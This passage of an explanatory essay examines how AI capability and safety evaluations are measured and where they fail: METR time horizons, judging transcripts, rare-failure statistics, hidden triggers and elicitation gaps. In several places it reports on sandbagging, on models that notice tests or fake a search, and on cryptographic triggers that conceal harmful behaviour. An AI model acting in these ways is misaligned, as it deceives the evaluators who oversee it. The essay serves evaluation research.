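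The trend is more sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Kwa also reports a concern from a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham, that if the estimates for the longest tasks are all too high or too low, METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

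A different objection is that the tasks are unlike real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. For 1 September 2026, he puts the best 80% horizon on benchmarks at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work, implying an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. However, he got the 26.7 hours by converting systems' scores on another index of capability into METR's units, not from a METR measurement, so the size of the gap depends on that conversion.

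METR agrees that there is a gap. Its tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and the people it timed had no more background than the AI systems did. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, and warns that an experienced employee who knows the project would be faster. It has also found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. Kwa adds that because developers train their models on automatically marked tasks, METR will overestimate real-world performance unless it makes its tasks more realistic than the developers' own, which is hard to do.

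Results also vary between fields. According to Kwa, horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. SWE-Lancer is a set of paid freelance programming jobs, whose prices should roughly reflect the hours involved. OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it, and Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why.

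Naam's comparison is a good reason not to predict an office's productivity from METR's chart, but it is weaker evidence about what a system could do under the best conditions. An agent that fails a task at OpenAI because nobody explained how a piece of code is used might succeed if given a page of notes.

### The tasks that Opus 4.6 completed

The results on individual tasks don't depend on the curve. According to Cotra, the suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. An incapable system is very unlikely to finish a day's programming by luck. METR also looks for reward hacking, in which a system gets credit without doing the task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them. The 14 completed tasks therefore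 show that Opus 4.6 can do at least some self-contained programming jobs that take a professional more than a working day, even if most of the tasks are somewhat shorter than METR thinks.

A claim about half of all such tasks has to rely on the curve, and it should use a more cautious number. Barry's lowest adjusted estimate, which excludes the public tasks and corrects for noise in the human times, is 5 hours 9 minutes. That is close to the lower limit of the published interval, but it has its own margin of error.

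The time horizon could exceed the upper limit of 66 hours, because that limit accounts for chance in which tasks METR included but not for a better set-up or a larger computing budget. METR saw a small effect from the set-up when it moved its tests to new software. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under the old software, probably because its prompts and tools suited them better.

### Longer tasks and tasks without a clear answer

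In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March she thought that was much too low. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information on METR's update of 20 November. According to that account, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

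The January suite could not have supported such a figure, since a working week is longer than any task in it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

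Adding long tasks is difficult partly because timing people on them takes so many hours. METR has typically had about four people attempt each task. Timing four people on each of 31 tasks that take 40 hours would require nearly 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person, and some of the attempts would fail. If METR relies on estimates instead, the new tasks will be subject to the same errors that Barry found in the old suite. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that difficulty may not keep rising steadily with human time beyond the old 30-hour limit. There could be another flat stretch, in which a large jump in the horizon would reflect only a small improvement.

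Open-ended tasks pose a different problem because no program can mark them. In one of METR's new tasks, AI systems designed tests of AI capability. METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another task, the systems scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These failures are weak evidence of a limit on what the systems can do, since another prompt or more attempts might have produced a useful design. But they show that a system able to finish a week-long programming task may do poorly on work that takes judgment, a difference that a single time horizon in hours would not reveal.

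## Reading how solved tasks were solved

METR dealt with its saturated suite by adding longer tasks, which are expensive to write and to time. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) also found saturation in nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks. An evaluator could look more closely at the tasks that systems already solve instead of writing harder ones. Two systems that pass the same task get the same mark, but their transcripts may show that one went straight to the answer and the other found it by chance after a dozen wrong steps.

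### What the mark leaves out

Evaluators already read transcripts to check whether a system deserved its mark. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read hundreds of them and collected further cases from published evaluations. Some agents had passed by copying a repair from the later history of the program they were meant to fix. Others had failed because a tool didn't work, and tool errors accounted for half or more of the failures in some tests. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports refusals and tool faults among 6,390 transcripts from the institute's own tests.

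A strong system and a weak one will both fail if their tools are broken, so such a failure has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and the evaluator should ignore it. The same goes for a pass that either system could have copied. Reading how the system worked lets the evaluator correct individual marks like these, but it is harder to tell from a correct solution reached without cheating how the system would do on problems it hasn't seen.

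### Predicting hard items from solved ones

Researchers from LASR Labs, AISI and elsewhere tested this on past models. Hamada, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, gathered answers to science questions, mathematics problems, coding tasks and cybersecurity challenges, and grouped the models by the half-year in which they came out. The test works as follows:

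1. An item response model, fitted to all the answers in a domain, gives each item a difficulty and a discrimination.
2. The seven or eight models from one half-year serve as references for predicting the models of the next.
3. An item counts as saturated if the three strongest references all solved it. The other items stay hidden, and each model's ability on them is what the methods have to predict.
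4. The researchers draw up to 100 saturated items from across the range of difficulty. They keep a model's transcript only if its first attempt was correct.
5. Each method learns from the references how transcripts relate to ability on the hidden items, then predicts the new models' ability from their transcripts.

Every transcript shows a success, so the marks don't distinguish the new models from one another. The baseline therefore gives each new model the average ability of the reference models.

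Hamada and colleagues compared four ways of using the transcripts. The simplest counts 13 features, such as length, the number of tool calls, and how often the model hedges or corrects itself, and fits a regression to them. Another uses a separate model to convert each transcript into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. In absolute scoring, a judge model reads one transcript and rates its author's capability from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, the judge reads two correct solutions to the same item and picks the one more likely to have come from the more capable model. It sees each pair in both orders, in case it tends to pick whichever comes first.

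The judge's choices need some calibration to give an estimate of ability. Suppose the judge prefers a new model to one reference in 74 of 100 comparisons. Adding 1 to each count to avoid infinities gives log odds of ln(75/27), or about 1.02. If the log odds among the references rise by 2 for each unit of difference in ability, the new model should be about 0.5 units above that reference. The final prediction is a weighted average of these estimates over all references and benchmarks, pulled somewhat towards the references' mean.

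Both gpt-oss-20b, which had an ability of 0.01 on the hidden items, and GLM-5.2, which had 1.71, correctly answered a science question about the possible energies of a simple quantum system. gpt-oss-20b recalled the result as a classic, while GLM-5.2 derived it. The judge, Kimi K2 Thinking, chose GLM-5.2's answer regardless of which answer it saw first, and praised its rigour. But the derivation gives the sum of the squares of +1 and −1 as 1 instead of 2. The judge missed this error, so it was rewarding the presence of a derivation more than its correctness. When it rated the answers one at a time, it gave both a 6.

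### How well it worked

The main results cover 16 models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted abilities.

| Domain | Baseline | Text features | Embeddings | Absolute scoring | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.70 | 1.69 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
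| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 1.57 | 1.29 | 1.48 | 0.26 |
| All domains | 1.37 | 0.86 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging had about a fifth of the baseline's squared error. The typical error fell by a little more than half, from about 1.2 to 0.5 units of ability. In coding, the typical error was under 0.4, less than half the 0.8-unit gap between the best model of late 2025 and the best of early 2026.

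Hamada and colleagues scored each method by the probability it had assigned to the ability they later measured, which penalises confident mistakes. Pairwise judging typically assigned the measured ability about twice the probability that the baseline did, and it was the only method significantly better than the baseline overall. When judged by squared error alone, embeddings and absolute scoring were also significantly better than the baseline, though only by about a quarter. Within single domains, the advantage of pairwise judging was significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics.

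The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that new models are no better than the last ones. Without reading any transcripts, an evaluator could assume that average ability will rise by as much as it did in the previous half-year. Based on the abilities Hamada and colleagues list for each model, this guess would have removed about 87% of the baseline's squared error in coding and 85% in cybersecurity for the models of early 2026, compared with 93% and 88% for pairwise judging. The comparison is rough, since the listed abilities are based on all the items and not just the hidden ones, but it suggests that much of the apparent success comes from noticing that models have improved.

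An evaluator can't use a trend to identify which new models are strong, though, and the transcripts do seem to help with that. The coding models of late 2025 varied a lot, with a variance in ability of about 0.6, but the pairwise predictions for them had a mean squared error of 0.17.

The result also depends on how saturation is defined. The main test counted an item as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it, so it included some items that weaker models failed. When Hamada and colleagues kept only items that every reference and every new model had solved, the pairwise error rose from 19% to 49% of the baseline's. It was slightly higher than the baseline's in science, 81% of it in mathematics, 40% in cybersecurity and 19% in coding. Part of the change arises because moving items to the hidden set changes the ability being predicted. But a short answer to a science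 question also leaves little room for differences between strong models to show, whereas an agent's transcript can run to dozens of pages.

Pairwise judging cost $55 to $105 for each half-year's models, and absolute scoring cost $2 to $7. Both are far less expensive than timing people on week-long tasks, which takes thousands of hours.

### Where the evidence was

Much of the information was in the models' reasoning and tool calls, though only the coding and cybersecurity transcripts contain tool calls. Hiding the reasoning notably weakened the pairwise predictions. The other methods depended less consistently on reasoning or tool calls. In coding, removing the reasoning raised the error of the text features by 1.13, and removing tool use raised the error of absolute scoring by 0.59. In science, mathematics and cybersecurity, removing the reasoning raised the error of the embeddings by no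 more than 0.25.

The location of the evidence in the transcripts varied by subject. In coding, the judge could beat the baseline after reading only the first, middle or last third of each transcript. In mathematics, either the first or the last third was enough, and in science, only the middle third was. In cybersecurity, the judge needed the last third.

Coding and cybersecurity transcripts also predicted ability in mathematics and science about as well as transcripts from those subjects did. But mathematics transcripts predicted coding ability with 18 times the error of coding transcripts. Hamada and colleagues can't say whether this asymmetry arose because the models were working as agents or because of the subjects themselves.

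### When the style of work changes

The method failed in mathematics in early 2025, when the study's first reasoning models appeared. These models write out long working before they answer, which the reference models from late 2024 did not do. The mean squared error was 0.24 for the three new models without such reasoning and 6.20 for the five reasoning models, because the judge rated the reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. These underestimates were larger than the rise in average mathematical ability since late 2024, which was about 1.4 units.

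The judge may have treated long, hesitant working as a sign of weakness, but that would explain only part of its error. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts only halved the error, and with so few models even that reduction could be chance. Text features did far worse, with an error of 578, presumably because the new transcripts were so unlike those used for calibration that the regression gave predictions far off the scale.

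This was the worst of several disappointing results. Hamada and colleagues ran ten historical tests, one in science and one in mathematics for each half-year from early 2024 to early 2026. Pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four of them. In two, it had the same error as the baseline, probably because the method falls back on the references' average when the judge's choices don't track ability. In the other two, both in mathematics, it did worse. In the early 2026 mathematics test, reading more transcripts increased the error, which suggests that the judge was biased.

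So an evaluator who infers ability from style is relying on a correlation that held among recent models. A fuller derivation is a sign of a stronger model only as long as stronger models write fuller derivations, and a new kind of training can quickly change that. The pairwise error grew with the time between the references and the new models. For the science models of early 2026, it was 0.25 with references from late 2025 and 10.39 with references from 2023. The error did not grow as new models moved further above the best reference, unlike the regressions from earlier models' answers, which failed on stronger models.

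The evaluator therefore has to recalibrate regularly, which requires items hard enough to measure the references. Transcripts can keep an ageing test useful for longer, but they can't fully replace hard items. Predictions based on transcripts, like any other predictions, also can't establish a floor.

### What closed models withhold

The main test used models whose reasoning anyone can read, but most of the strongest models are closed. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, says that the company's interface never returns Claude's raw reasoning. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but most recent versions return it only on request. An evaluator with ordinary access therefore sees the answer and any tool calls, but not the false starts between them. A summary may leave out the hesitations that a judge would use to compare two systems.

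Hamada and colleagues tried six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on coding, with reasoning hidden for every model. Pairwise judging beat the baseline on all six. This is encouraging for tasks in which the tool calls record most of the work. The researchers did not repeat the test in science or mathematics, where an evaluator who can't see the reasoning has only the written answer.

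Even full access may reveal less in future. According to the news site Transformer, AISI found that, without writing out any reasoning, GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take an expert about half an hour.

### Solving the task but looking weaker

To hide its ability on an ordinary test, a system has to get answers wrong. If evaluators start to judge systems by their style, a system could keep its perfect score and write like a weaker model. Hamada and colleagues did not test this, and neither did the closest experiments. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to imitate a weaker one. The model's transcripts showed nothing suspicious, but it imitated the weaker one's wrong answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did, and that Astra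 could underperform undetected when told to.

It is therefore an open question whether a model can solve every item and still fool a pairwise judge into underestimating it, though this may not be difficult. The judge in the quantum example preferred GLM-5.2 because it wrote out a derivation, so a model that left out its derivations might lower its estimated ability without lowering its score. This could happen without any intent to deceive, for example if a developer trained the model to give shorter answers.

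## No successes in a thousand attempts

An evaluator can study how a system solved its tasks only if it solved some. Suppose she asks a system 1,000 times to find a way into a well-protected computer, and it fails every time. Its success rate might be zero, or it might be 1 in 10,000, in which case someone who made a million tries would get in about a hundred times. How much she can rule out depends first on whether the system has the same chance of success on every try.

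### The 3/n rule

If the system succeeds with probability p on each try and the tries are independent, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The evaluator wants the largest p at which such a run of failures would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

If a system succeeds on each independent try with probability p, its chance of failing all n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. At any higher success rate, the system would have had more than a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Zero successes in 1,000 tries therefore imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate below about 0.3%, or 1 in 333. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n, or 0.46%.

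Drug companies use the same rule when a feared side effect never occurs in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces discussion of the rule in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for them. The same question applies to tests of AI. If the scoring recognises only half of all successes, 1,000 recorded failures put the true success rate below 0.6% instead of 0.3%.

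The attempts must also be independent. If the 1,000 attempts were 100 at each of ten tasks, they might provide little more information than ten results, as with METR's repeated attempts. Ten failures show only that the system can do fewer than 26% of such tasks.

### A million tries

Even 1,000 independent failures hardly distinguish a low success rate from none.

| True success rate | Chance of no success in 1,000 tries | Expected successes in a million tries |
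|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 10 |

A system that can never succeed will fail all 1,000 attempts, and one with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 90% chance of doing the same. Observing 1,000 failures therefore favors the first possibility by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. To be 95% confident that a million attempts have at most a 5% chance of producing any success, an evaluator would need to see about 58 million failures without a success.

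A low success rate is most useful to someone who can easily recognise a success. A burglar trying a million combinations knows when the safe opens, but a doctor given a million suggested diagnoses, one hundred of them right, gains nothing because she can't easily tell which ones they are.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. When each model gave its single most probable answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully and Olmo-3-7B answered 0.3%. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Olmo to 18%. These results depend on whether a model refuses as well as on what it is able to do, but the arithmetic of repeated attempts is the same for tests of ability.

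Some of the increase could come from scoring errors. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests, even if the model always refused. But the judge flagged answers to so few of the requests given to Olmo that its error rate must be well below that, at least for Olmo's answers.

Generating 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose each harmful answer is 1,000 times as probable under the altered model. Then 50 harmful answers in 500 samples count as 0.05, which gives an estimated rate of 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the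 original model directly would take 10,000 tries, on average, to produce one harmful answer. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

### Behaviour that appears only on rare inputs

Angell and colleagues also had another model, Grok-3, reword each request 25 times, with no attempt to trick the models being tested. For one request, the most effective rewording raised a model's estimated chance of answering harmfully from about 1 in a million to 19%. An evaluator who saw a thousand refusals of the original wording would have learned almost nothing about the new one. The 3/n rule applies only to questions drawn in the same way as the ones she tested.

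*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) works out how badly a limited test can mislead. It considers a model that behaves safely except on certain inputs, called triggers. For example, a company might seldom test its self-driving car in snow, then sell it to someone who lives where it snows all winter.

If a random test question is a trigger with probability ε (epsilon), m questions include at least one with probability

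1 − (1 − ε)^m.

Setting this probability to 95% gives m ≈ 3/ε, which is the 3/n rule solved for n. An evaluator needs about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing a trigger that turns up once in 1,000 questions, and about 4,600 for a 99% chance.

Better statistics don't help while mε is small. Srivastava proves this with a standard technique, the two-point method, which compares just two possible models. One is safe, and the other is identical except that it does harm on triggers. Triggers make up a share ε of test questions and a larger share δ (delta) of the questions in real use. If each trigger causes extra harm L, on a scale from 0 to 1, the average harm in real use differs between the two models by δL. The core of the argument is short:

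1. Give both models the same m random questions. With probability (1 − ε)^m, none is a trigger.
2. In that case both models answer in the same way, so any method of estimating harm must give the same estimate for both.
3. The true values are δL apart, so the two errors add up to at least δL and average at least δL/2.

The average error over the two models is therefore, for any method, at least (δL/2)(1 − ε)^m. Srivastava's published bound has a 4 in place of the 2, so it is weaker than necessary.

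Suppose an AI system may have a trigger that appears in one in a million test questions but one in a hundred questions in use, and that always causes the maximum harm. After 1,000 tests with no harm, the average harm in use could be either 0 or 1% of the maximum, and the evaluator can hardly do better than guess 0.5%.

### Testers who choose their questions

An evaluator who chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers might hope to close in on the trigger, as an adaptive test closes in on a system's ability. Srivastava rules this out by scattering the triggers at random. A hash function gives every possible question a number between 0 and 1, and questions with numbers below ε are triggers. The numbers for any m different questions are independent, so a miss gives no hint about where to look next. However she chooses, each new question hits a trigger with probability ε, and m questions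 do so with probability at most mε. In the worst case, her expected error is at least

(εL/4)(1 − mε).

This bound is much weaker than the first because it contains ε instead of δ. Triggers scattered evenly over all questions are, on average, as rare in use as in testing. If the trigger rate ε is 1 in 10,000 and the test has 1,000 questions, the guaranteed error is only about 0.002 percentage points, though a million uses would include about a hundred triggers. Srivastava acknowledges that this construction cannot make a trigger rare in testing but common in use.

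Srivastava uses a cryptographic tool called a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input to the model has two parts, and the model misbehaves only if applying the function to the second part gives the first. If each part is 128 bits long, a random input meets this condition about once in 3 × 10³⁸ tries. Someone with the key can calculate a matching second part for any first part, so every input in real use can make the model misbehave.

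The proof assumes that functions of this kind exist, which nobody has proved, and that the tester cannot run the function. If she could run it, she could pick any second part, calculate the first from it, and immediately have a trigger.

A random 128-bit password would have much the same effect without relying on any unproved assumption, as long as the tester can ask only a limited number of questions. In both cases, the tester fails because the users know a secret that she doesn't. Researchers have also used secrets in this way to deliberately hide a model's ability.

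These are all worst cases, and Srivastava says they don't imply that ordinary trained models have such triggers. They also assume that the model shows no sign of its harmful behaviour on any other input. In the car example, the evaluator partly chooses the value of ε, since a tester who thinks of snow can test in snow. Srivastava also shows that an evaluator can avoid these limits by inspecting a model's internal workings. In that result, however, the evaluator can use inputs from real use, where the trigger is common, and ordinary tests on those inputs would find it too.

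### Testing on real conversations

The most direct way to make triggers as common in testing as in use is to take test questions from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with OpenAI's existing models, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. OpenAI has started to use this method before it releases models, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

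One advantage of simulated conversations is that the new model is less likely to notice it is being tested. When GPT-5.2 was asked to classify transcripts, it labeled 99 to 100% of those from ordinary tests as tests, but only about 5% of the real conversations and about 5% of the simulated ones. A model could in principle use the difference between ordinary tests and real conversations as a trigger for changing its behavior.

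The sample still has to be large. After the release of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 samples of real use for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. The 3/n rule would put the rate of any particular kind below 1 in 230,000. But an audit can easily miss a single bad reply among 700,000, so they assumed it would catch a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten different new kinds. With these precautions, they could rule out only rates above about 1 in 35,000. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have only a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

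A sample of real conversations can also give the wrong rate. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five, but the simulation underestimated by a factor of 21 how often GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation's software and the software that users had.

### Forecasting from the probabilities of outputs

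An evaluator learns more from a failure if she knows how close the model came to succeeding. Language models calculate a probability for each possible next word. Anyone who can read these probabilities can work out how likely a particular answer was, even if the model never gave it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such probabilities to predict behaviour that had not yet appeared.

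Researchers had a model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all designed to draw out a particular piece of information. For each question, they calculated the probability that a Claude model would reply with one specific harmful sentence. They then used the probabilities for samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other questions.

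The forecast relies on a pattern from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. If Q(n) is the probability for the riskiest of n questions, −ln Q(n) shrinks as a power of n. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in questions has cut −ln Q(n) by a third. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the riskiest of 10,000 questions will have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to the ten riskiest questions in the sample.

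Of the forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Elsewhere, the paper reports 72% for forecasts of the riskiest question, with an average error of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than a thousand on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, so the average absolute error was under 2 percentage points.

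Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind because they give false reassurance. 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the probabilities instead of only the highest ones.

The probability of one fixed sentence is a crude measure, since a model could give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled 100 or 500 answers to each question from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the riskiest question would succeed more than half the time.

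All these forecasts assume that the test questions come from the same source as the questions asked in deployment, but Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may change their questions in response to the model. The ten riskiest questions must also be extreme enough to show the shape of the rest of the tail. Nobody has checked the forecasts at the scale of real deployment, since the deployments in the experiments had at most about a thousand times as many questions as the test.

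The method doesn't contradict Srivastava's result, because it relies on a harmful answer becoming gradually more probable from one question to the next, which doesn't happen in Srivastava's models. If the probability is zero on every question except a trigger, the evaluator has nothing to extrapolate from.

### Approaching a rare behaviour in steps

Another method needs only the model's answers, so it also works on closed models. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with random prompts and score how severe each response is. They keep the prompts with the most severe responses, make small changes to them, and discard any change that lowers the severity score below the current threshold. They then raise the threshold and repeat.

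The probability is the product of the shares that pass each stage. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of three thresholds and a fifth of the final set reach the target, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. Eshra and colleagues obtained estimates from as few as 200 responses, where direct sampling would probably have found nothing.

Eshra and colleagues looked for excessively long answers in ten open models and in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and for endless repetition in the open models only. Both behaviours come in degrees, so the search can build on prompts that come closer to producing them. A task marked only pass or fail gives no such guidance, though partial credit might. The prompts were also artificial, built from random points in another model's numerical representation of words. They therefore say that their figures are for comparing models under controlled conditions,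 not for estimating how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

### What a finite sample can estimate

Some quantities depend so heavily on rare events that no finite sample is large enough to estimate them in general. *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) examines which measures of model quality an evaluator can use to compare two models, given a sample of real data. A measure is strongly evaluable if a large enough sample lets her pick the better model, or one that is as close to it by that measure as she likes, whatever the models and the real data are.

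Any fixed list of pass/fail tests meets this standard. The measure is the largest gap on any test in the list between the model's pass rate and that of real data. Each result is 0 or 1, so missing an event that occurs once in a million times can change a pass rate by at most one millionth.

Even if the evaluator allows every conceivable pass/fail test, she can still pick a model whose largest gap is at most about three times the other's. Aiyer and colleagues show that no method can guarantee a factor below three.

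Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence fails even this weaker standard. It uses logarithms to measure how far a model's probabilities are from the real ones, and it has no upper limit. Suppose two models assign practically the same probabilities to all text, except that one gives zero probability to a sentence that appears in one of every million documents. That model's KL divergence is infinite, but a sample of 1,000 documents would miss the sentence 99.9% of the time, and the two models would then look equally good.

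Aiyer and colleagues prove a similar result for the average of any single score that can grow large enough. An evaluator can therefore estimate how often a system succeeds at something dangerous, to within about 3/n if she sees no successes in n attempts. She can't estimate the average damage this way unless she also knows an upper limit on the damage one success could do.

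## The same model with more effort

The 3/n rule limits a system's success rate only for the set-up tested, and a better set-up can raise that rate greatly. In a 2024 test called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. Project Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding, the software that runs a model's commands, shows it the results and keeps track of its work. The model then exploited 71% of the flaws on its first attempt and 100% with several attempts. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) uses this case to argue that a test can't show what a model is unable to do.

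The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test drew out of a system and the best performance anyone could have drawn out of it. It can be large even if the system tries its hardest. Nobody can measure the gap directly, because nobody knows the best possible performance. An evaluator can only put in more effort and see how much the score changes. *Frontier Lag* (2026) therefore argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is a claim about one test configuration.

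### Where the gap comes from

Any part of elicitation, from the prompt to further training, can contribute to the gap. A prompt alone doubled GPT-4.5's win rate in the Turing test. Scaffolding can matter as much, and the developer's own scaffolding isn't always the best. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, the model had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's scaffolding and less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex software, though on a slightly different set of tasks.

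In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed ways to improve a finished model and estimated the compute-equivalent gain of each. This is how many times more computing power the developer would have needed in training to get the same result. For example, Toolformer, a small model that had learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3's training had taken about 20 times as much computing power, so Toolformer's gain was more than 20.

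Most of the methods had gains above 5, and the extra training they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' published results, and a gain in arithmetic doesn't bring all the other improvements that a training run 20 times larger would. But the low cost meant that many people could afford to enhance a model like GPT-4 even though they could never have built one, since its training cost an estimated $50 million.

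Transcripts can show the evaluator which failures more effort would probably fix. METR (2024) recommends sorting failures into "spurious" and "real" ones. A spurious failure, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions, has an easy fix that works on nearly any task. The evaluator should fix it and rerun the task, or even count the attempt as a success. A real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, has no obvious fix. The evaluator should try to overcome it on practice tasks, but count it as a failure if it occurs in the final test. Some failures fall in between, because the habit that causes them helps on other tasks. METR described these categories as informed guesses and had not tested whether real failures resist further effort.

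### Ten times the budget

The computing budget is the easiest thing to vary, because the evaluator only has to let the system run longer. Evaluators usually measure this budget in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and count everything the model reads and writes.

AISI and the security company Irregular tried much larger budgets on capture-the-flag exercises, where the system solves a security puzzle to find a hidden string. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, success rates rose by about the same number of points each time the budget doubled. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. The average attempt at the higher limit cost about $10, so the total cost depends mainly on the number of tasks and repeats.

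AISI also built a simulated company network that takes an AI system 32 steps to break into. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no special skill. The best run in that study completed 22 steps. A later model finished all 32, but no model has done so with a budget below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. Even a thousand failures by that later model at 10 million tokens would have revealed almost nothing about what it could do with a larger budget.

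AISI found that in cybersecurity and software engineering, the number of tokens a system needs for a task rises almost in proportion to the time a person needs. A low token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first and shortens the estimated time horizon. For the strongest models on AISI's cyber tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

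In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues extended the experiment to other fields. They gave three Anthropic models and three OpenAI models up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task. A model could submit many answers during one attempt. In half of the attempts, it was shown whether each answer was right, and in the other half it was shown only that the answer had been saved.

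The table shows how much the average score rose between the top of the usual budget range and the new limit. Some budgets grew much more than others, so the last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, assuming each tenfold increase raises the score by the same amount.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | New limit | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
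| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
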